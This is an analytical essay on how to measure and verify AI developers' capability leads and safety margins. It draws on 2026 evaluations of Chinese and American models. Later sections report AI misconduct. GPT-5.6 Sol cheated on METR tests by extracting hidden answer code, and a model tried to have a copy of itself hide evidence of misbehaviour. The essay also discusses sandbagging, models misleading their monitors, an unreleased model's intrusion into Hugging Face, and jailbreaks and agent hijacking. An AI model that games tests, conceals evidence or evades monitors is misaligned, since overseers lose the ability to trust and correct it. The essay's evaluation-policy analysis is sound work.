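Results also vary within a domain. GLM-5.2 nearly tied Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 91.4% against 92.9%. In software, it trailed by only 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but scored 41.7% against 80.1% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

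Measuring a developer's lag in points can rank the domains differently than measuring it in months. GLM-5.2 trailed by the most points in cyber, but its lag in months was shorter there than overall. American models improved so quickly at hacking in spring 2026 that a large difference in scores represented only a few months of progress.

Other Chinese models have had similar profiles. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but 39 points behind on a set of hacking challenges. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.1, was also furthest behind in software and cyber.

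Even the leading American developers don't lead consistently within cyber. On ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CAISI's 285 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6%. The difference on ExploitBench is more than ten times its standard error, a measure of how much scores vary by chance, so Anthropic's lead in building attacks is well established. OpenAI's lead on the challenges is only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be luck.

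### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much a verdict can depend on the tests behind it. The model was released on July 16, 2026, and the next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had taken first place in a public ranking of front-end code (the part of a website that users see), where people vote for the results they prefer. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it also came third on a general index and first on a test of automating office software.

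A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their results on ExploitBench. The most serious outcome on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20.

The comparison of 0 with 20 counts only complete successes, so it makes Kimi K3 look weaker than it is. ExploitBench also gives credit for intermediate steps, and Kimi K3 scored 32% on that measure. The best American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

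The two institutes also ran the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker with ten tries would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3 would fall well below a capability threshold that required full control of a browser, but it might be above one that required taking over a small, undefended network.

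The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. The institutes also switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, such as filters, to find out what the models could do at their best. Scores also differ between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so it is safer to compare models within a single assessment.

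Moonshot's Kimi K3 was uneven outside cyber too. It scored about 39% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. But it matched Fable 5 at writing efficient programs for AI chips, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Such programs make experiments faster and cheaper, so Moonshot may be closer to the leaders in this part of AI research than in hacking.

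Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on Epoch's, according to scaling01's estimates. Five months is near the low end of the lags Epoch AI has found for Chinese models since 2023, which range from 4 to 14 months and average seven. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, but none covered hacking or biology, the two domains whose dangers are most widely agreed on. The results therefore tell readers a good deal about Kimi K3 as a product but don't show how far it lags in those domains.

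### Training on a rival's answers

One proposed explanation for this profile is *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Fable. The Decoder links the accusation to the cyber results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a company that collected Claude's answers would get many about programming and office work but few about attacks. A model trained on them could do well on ordinary tests without learning to build exploits.

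Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the exchanges targeted coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, and vision. Several of these are strengths of Kimi K3. But customers also pay for these skills, so Moonshot had reason to train for them anyway.

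The evidence that distillation explains the gap is weak. The two institutes' assessment doesn't mention distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to a lack of evidence. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes that distillation from American models contributed little at most, and credits Moonshot's own improvements in training. Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, which left little time to train on Fable 5's answers.

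Filters on hacking also can't explain why Kimi K3 did badly at very hard mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. Moonshot may have concentrated on popular tests and commercially useful skills, which would explain both gaps more simply. Some critics accused it of "benchmaxxing", or training for high test scores at the expense of general use, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In its announcement, Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

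The reason Moonshot trails in hacking affects how long Anthropic's lead will last. If Moonshot depends on Claude's answers, Anthropic's filters protect that lead as well as prevent misuse. If Moonshot hasn't trained much for hacking, it could catch up sooner than its present lag suggests.

### Four ways to reach one verdict

Suppose a developer wants to know how far ahead it is of a single rival. These are invented figures for the rival's lag, with a negative number where the rival is ahead:

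| Capability | Rival's lag in months |
|---|---|
| General performance | 6 |
| AI research | 2 |
| Cyber | −3 |
| Biology | 8 |
| Safety work | 5 |

The average is 3.6 months. Using it assumes that a lead in one domain makes up for a deficit in another. That assumption is reasonable for a customer who wants one assistant for many jobs, but not when judging dangerous abilities. The average also counts some abilities twice, because general performance already reflects skill at programming and science.

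Another problem with averaging test scores is that easy tests pull the gap towards zero. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the average gap in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. Chinese developers have clearly made progress, but an average can't show whether they are 3% behind everywhere or level in most domains and far behind in one. Adding more mathematics tests to CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 would have reduced the average gap without changing the model's hacking skill.

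A weighted average lets the developer give dangerous domains more weight. The developer still has to assume that enough months of lead in biology can make up for a month's deficit in cyber, and that somebody can determine how many months are enough. In the example, if the other four capabilities share the remaining weight equally, cyber has to count for 64% of the total before the average lead falls to zero. With any smaller weight, the developer would conclude that it had time to spare even though its rival was already ahead in hacking. A developer that chose its own weights could also pick ones that gave the answer it wanted.

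A stricter rule is to recognise a lead only if the developer is ahead in every domain. This prevents a strong result in biology from offsetting a weak one in cyber, but it treats all domains as equally important and small differences as real. CAISI (2025) compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's GPT-5. On a mathematics test with 58 problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%, a difference of less than one problem. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%. If each test counted as a domain, the small difference in mathematics would be enough to rule out an OpenAI lead.

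The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as evaluators add domains. If the results are independent, a developer with a 90% chance of coming first in each of ten domains has only a 35% chance of coming first in all ten. A company could therefore lose its lead because of a better test of high-school mathematics, even if no one is less safe as a result.

Using the smallest lead among the dangerous domains avoids this, because mathematics no longer counts. In the example, the smallest lead is −3 months, in cyber. This method assumes that the developer's weakest dangerous domain determines how long it can wait, which is closer to how catastrophes happen, since an attacker needs only one dangerous ability.

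The smallest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a developer's true lead is four months in each of three domains, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of two months. The smallest estimate will average about 2.3 months, and with ten domains it will average about 0.9. A developer that measured more domains would therefore appear to have a smaller lead, even if its true lead were the same in all of them.

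A more serious problem is that the length of a lead doesn't determine how much danger there is. A rival that is three months ahead in hacking poses little immediate threat if both companies' models are still years from being able to carry out dangerous attacks. But an eight-month lead in biology is too short if both companies' models are close to the threshold for dangerous capability and the developer needs ten months to build its safeguards.

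### Safety margins

The *safety margin* replaces the rival's distance from the leader with its distance from a dangerous level. For each domain,

safety margin = months until the fastest rival reaches the threshold − months the leader's safeguards still need

Safeguards here include both restrictions on the leader's own model and defences against other people's models, such as repairs to vulnerable software. In the invented example, the margins might look like this:

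| Domain | Rival reaches the threshold | Leader's safeguards are ready | Safety margin | Leader reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Month 1 | Month 3 | −2 months | Month 4 |
| AI research | Month 7 | Month 6 | 1 month | Month 5 |
| Biology | Month 12 | Month 4 | 8 months | Month 4 |

The last column is the rival's date minus its lag, assuming that both companies keep up the same pace. For example, the rival is two months behind in AI research and reaches the threshold in month 7, so the leader reaches it in month 5.

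In AI research, the leader would cross the threshold a month before its safeguards were ready. It could wait that month and still cross a month before its rival. A second month of delay would use up the lead, and any further delay would let the rival cross first.

In biology, the leader doesn't need to delay its model, because its safeguards will be ready when the model reaches the threshold. If they take longer than expected, it can hold the model back for up to eight months before the rival has the same ability. The leader might also move some of its biology safety staff to cyber defence. If that got the cyber defences ready in month 1 but delayed the biology safeguards until month 10, the margins would become zero in cyber and two months in biology. The leader would have to withhold its model's biology skills for six months, using part of its biology lead to become safer in cyber.

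The negative margin in cyber, by contrast, means that the rival's model will reach the threshold two months before the defences are ready, and no delay by the leader can prevent that. The leader's own model can be safe, since the safeguards will be ready a month before it reaches the threshold. If the leader holds its model back, criminals will have one source of the ability instead of two, which still helps if the rival restricts access to its model. The delay would achieve much less if the rival releases its model's parameters to the public.

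A pause could make the cyber problem worse. Without one, the rival has the only model above the threshold for three months. If the leader stops all training for a month to finish its AI research safeguards, that becomes four months, and defenders wait a month longer for an equally strong model. The leader could avoid this by continuing to train but not using the new model for AI research until those safeguards are ready.

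The developer would make a worse decision if it relied on any single figure. If it relied on the average and paused for 3.6 months, it would cross the AI research threshold in month 8.6, well after its rival. If it relied on the smallest lead, −3 months, it would conclude that it had no time to pause, and might skip the one-month wait that AI research requires and that it has time for.

The same calculation helps with open-weight models in general. After Kimi K3's release, Interconnects put their lag behind closed models at about three to five months. It describes this lag as a natural buffer for reducing risks, but considers three, six and nine months all very short. If a defence takes a year to build, each of those lags gives a negative margin unless work on the defence starts well before the closed models become dangerous.

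Margins are harder to estimate than leads. A developer has to forecast how fast its rival will improve and how long its own safeguards will take, and both forecasts can be badly wrong. If the errors in each forecast have a standard deviation of two months, the one-month margin in AI research has a 36% chance of being negative. A cautious developer would treat the margin as roughly zero and start work on the safeguards earlier.

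The calculation also depends on where the threshold is. Kimi K3's results show that two reasonable definitions of dangerous hacking can put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. If thresholds are too high, every margin will look comfortable, and if a danger has no threshold, its margin can't be calculated.

### Several rivals

A frontier developer usually has more than one rival, and the closest one can differ by domain. In July 2026, the top three models on one general index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot and were within three points of one another, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 had been first since June 9, but its lead had shrunk from four points to one. Among the publicly compared models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was closest to Fable 5 overall, while Moonshot's model was ahead in front-end code.

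Suppose a developer compares itself with three invented rivals in the domains with thresholds:

| Rival | Lag in cyber | Lag in AI research | Lag in biology | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Q | 5 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| R | 6 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The developer is three months ahead of each rival on average, and a general ranking would probably put it first. But it leads in no domain, because a different rival is ahead in each one. Comparing it with one rival at a time hides this, because each comparison shows it comfortably ahead.

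A developer therefore has to identify the fastest rival separately for each threshold. In this example, it would use P's progress to calculate its margin in cyber, Q's in AI research and R's in biology. If only one of these rivals agreed to slow down, the developer would gain time in only one domain. People who want to cause harm can also combine models, using P's to break into a laboratory's computers and R's to understand what they find.

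The more rivals a developer has, the sooner one of them is likely to reach a given threshold, even if none is especially strong. If five rivals each have an independent 20% chance of reaching it within six months, the chance that at least one does is 67%. The true figure is probably lower, because the chances are partly linked: companies copy one another's methods and compete for the same chips. It is still higher than the 20% chance for a single rival.

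For misuse, a developer might reasonably ignore rivals whose safeguards work and measure its margin against the fastest careless one. R is three months ahead of the developer in biology, but if R protects its biology model well, the relevant rival may be Q, which is five months behind. The developer can't ignore a careful rival so easily in AI research, because that rival can still take the lead and start improving faster.

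### Weak safeguards and weak security

CAISI tests safeguards as well as capabilities, and a developer can lead in one and trail in the other. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American models. NIST also reported that agents based on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to be hijacked, which means following malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

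By July 2026 the results for the best Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, were less one-sided. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but CAISI's continued search for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American models. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly described a cyberattack, but it refused none of the ten technical tasks in which CAISI asked it to build exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

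Weak safeguards can leave a developer without time to use its lead in capability safely, even though they don't reduce the lead itself. In the margin example, the leader is eight months ahead in biology and needs four months to finish its safeguards. If it had neglected them and needed 13 months, its margin would be −1 month. It would reach the threshold in month 4 but have to withhold the ability for nine months, until a month after its rival had reached the threshold too.

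Weak security against theft shortens the lead. If the rival steals the leader's model as soon as the model crosses the biology threshold, the rival gets the ability in month 4 instead of month 12, and the margin falls from eight months to zero. Distillation, in which a rival trains on a model's answers, can have a similar but weaker effect, because the rival may acquire only some of the model's abilities. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign. A leader that sells access to its best programming model may therefore have a less secure lead in programming than in abilities that its filters keep from customers.

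A capability lead over a rival is less useful if the rival's safeguards are poor. CAISI compared hacking skills with the American models' outer safeguards switched off, so its scores don't show how much help an ordinary customer could get. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, but the public version of Opus 4.8 has safeguards against such work. A criminal might therefore get further with GLM-5.2, the weaker model, because it complies with such requests.

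Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Interconnects warns that if the United States banned open-weight models, American security teams would be left with models that restrict cyber work, while attackers elsewhere could use Chinese models without those limits. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. A developer that leads in hacking can reduce this disadvantage by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If it keeps the model to itself, defenders may have to rely on the same weaker models as their attackers.

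## Which leads can be verified while rivals keep their models secret?

CAISI and AISI could compare Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 with American models because they had access to all of them. A developer deciding whether to pause also needs to know about models its rivals haven't shown anyone. Anthropic's promise to delay, for example, will rarely bind it if the company can't get clear evidence that its competitors are far behind.

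Uncertainty about the size of a lead can keep a developer from using much of it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that it is eight months ahead and a 40% chance that it is one month ahead. Its expected lead is 5.2 months. If it pauses for five months, it has a 40% chance of falling behind. If it pauses for only one month, it has a 60% chance of leaving unused seven months that it could have spent on safety.

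### How the four leads compare

| Lead | Can outsiders measure it on released models? | Can they see it before release? | Reasons to overstate or hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | Yes, with public benchmarks | Rarely | Overstate it to win customers and investors |
| AI research | Partly, because much depends on staff, chips and private tools | Only through indirect signs, such as hiring | Overstate it to investors, or understate it to avoid duties that begin at a threshold |
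| Dangerous capabilities | Fairly well in cyber, less well in biology | Rarely, except after an accident | Advertise hacking skill to security teams, or understate it to avoid restrictions |
| Safety work | Only for problems with clear scores | Rarely | Overstate it to reassure governments and the public |

Chan and colleagues think third parties could use public sources to estimate how many researchers an AI company employs and how it divides its computing power. But two companies with the same staff and chips may still differ greatly in how much research their AI systems do.

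The threshold for AI research also gives companies a reason to word their claims carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly put its speedup below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. The public statement matched the company's best guess but omitted how close it was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

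The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the closest thing to a public ranking for safety work, grades companies' practices. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. A company can earn a good grade with an established safety framework and openness about its work, even if its models are no better than a rival's at safety research. The index therefore doesn't measure how much safety work a developer could finish during a pause.

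### Models that companies keep to themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

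Announced successes, such as a famous proof, show that the hidden models are strong, but not which company is ahead. Each company decides which successes to announce, and a proof doesn't show how often the model fails or how good it is at hacking.

If companies hold back different amounts of progress, a public ranking can put the wrong one first. These scores are invented, on a scale like that of the Epoch index:

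| Developer | Best public model | Best internal model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 171 |
| B | 162 | 176 |

If models improve by 14 points a year, A's public model is 2.6 months ahead of B's, but B's private model is 4.3 months ahead of A's. If A trusts the public ranking and pauses for two months, it will end up more than six months behind B.

The error is likely to be worst for careful companies, because a developer that spends longer testing its models before release will look weaker than an equally capable one that releases them immediately. Mills reports that people inside both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If one company did so and the other didn't, the public ranking would mostly reflect that decision.

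Tests of released models are a reasonable guide to the help criminals can get now, because criminals can't use a model that its developer keeps private unless they steal it. In AI research, the internal model matters more, because the developer can already use it to build its successor. An internal model can also cause harm by itself, as unreleased OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

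### How test conditions change the result

Even when evaluators have a model, its score depends on the software around it, which determines what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup as 79%.

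Anthropic is about 9 points ahead if both models use the standard setup, but OpenAI appears to be 21 points ahead if its adapted score is compared with Anthropic's standard one. The standard setup treats the models alike, but may handicap a model built to work with other tools. The adapted setup is closer to what OpenAI can get out of its own model, which is what matters for a lead in AI research. Anthropic would need the same chance to adapt the setup to Claude before the companies could be compared on that basis.

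The treatment of cheating can make an even bigger difference. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
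|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Suppose a rival's model never cheats and has a 16-hour horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rival is almost two months ahead of Sol under the first rule and more than 14 months behind under the last. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

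A test is *saturated* when the best models have almost mastered it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a stronger OpenAI model can't score higher with the same setup. If a rival reaches 100% six months later, the two companies will look level, even if OpenAI has made further progress in the meantime.

Safeguards can also hide what a model can do. Suppose two models can each solve 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, but one company's filters block 45 of those solutions and the other's block 5. Someone testing the public versions would get scores of 15 and 55. These scores show how much help an ordinary customer can get, but not that the models are equally skilled. To find that out, evaluators need versions without filters, which only the developer can provide for a closed model. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol alongside the final one. Evaluators can remove the safeguards from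 an open-weight model themselves, so they can study a rival's open model more thoroughly than a closed one.

A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging* when it is deliberate. METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

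This 2026 evidence shows that models may be able to hide their abilities, but not how much any model has lowered its score. The cheating METR saw would have raised Sol's score if METR had counted it as success. But if stronger models are better at recognising tests, sandbagging could lower the leader's scores the most and make its lead look shorter than it is.

### Evaluators inside the companies

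Independent evaluators who work inside a company can avoid some of these problems, because they can study its internal models and see how it tests them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluator Apollo Research, argues that testing only a model's final version, shortly before release, is too late. Apollo points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

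In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to study this information and publish their conclusions.

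This approach suits a lead in AI research, because most of the evidence for one is commercially sensitive. METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows how much access it can give evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, but they didn't have unrestricted access to unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

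The study could measure Anthropic's own progress better than its position in the industry. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

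The think tank IFP found a similar disagreement. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. An evaluator would need equally good data from several companies to tell whether Anthropic had pulled ahead or had only measured its progress differently.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as their subjects. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review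 of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

These projects could show whether OpenAI's safeguards work, which would help estimate a safety margin. They are much less suited to confirming a lead in general performance, AI research or hacking, because they focus on how models behave and how OpenAI controls them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside researchers employee-level access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement doesn't meet the pledge. The arrangement does allow Apollo to explain the limits of its work publicly, which would let readers tell whether Apollo-looked for a problem and found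 nothing or couldn't look.

### Comparing one company with another

An evaluator at a single company can establish that company's level, but a lead also depends on the rival's level. METR is unusually well placed to compare companies because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. The report examined the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies, but an evaluator with similar access could give all four companies' secret models the same capability tests.

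Permission to publish the comparison is a bigger obstacle. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence was published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In the evaluation of Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but a ranking of secret models would be far more commercially sensitive. A published comparison would therefore probably need the consent of every company in it, and a company that expected to come last would have little reason to agree.

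The evaluator could make agreement easier by reporting only whether the leader is more than six months ahead in AI research, without revealing scores or either company's research methods. That report could give Anthropic the clear evidence its promise to delay requires. But a company that learned it was more than six months behind might cut its safety testing to catch up.

Companies can also test each other's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 for alignment and misuse. Doing the same for dangerous capabilities would settle some disputes about test conditions, but each company would have to let its closest rival study its strongest model.

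A government institute is better placed to compare companies, because it doesn't compete with them and can give every model the same test before release. These tests would work well for general performance and hacking ability, but they would show little about the speed of a company's research and would miss any model the company never planned to release. The institute also needs enough staff to keep up. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

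Shared reporting can cover activity inside companies that tests of finished models miss. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect confidential data, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert controls. They suggest that governments might combine the data into industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets and show whether AI research was speeding up, but not which company was ahead. To confirm a lead, governments would have to keep separate figures for each company.

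| Method | General performance | AI research | Dangerous capabilities | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at one company | Its level, but not its lead | Its pace, but not its lead | Its level, but not its lead | Its methods and some results |
| One evaluator at several companies | Yes, with their consent | Roughly, with their consent | Yes in cyber, less clearly in biology | Partly |
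| Government tests before release | Yes, for models it receives | Very little | Yes in cyber, less clearly in biology | Only on problems with clear scores |
| Reports to government, by company | Only if they include test scores | Partly | Partly, through tests and incidents | Partly, through data on how much AI helps |

All these methods depend on a rival's cooperation or on a government with authority over it. American evaluators can't count on either when the rival is Chinese. They can test Moonshot's open-weight models thoroughly, but Moonshot may have stronger models that it hasn't released. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies improve how they collect and analyze intelligence on foreign AI development. An agency might then be able to warn an American developer that a foreign rival was close, but it probably couldn't share the evidence, so the developer would have to decide how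 far to trust the warning.
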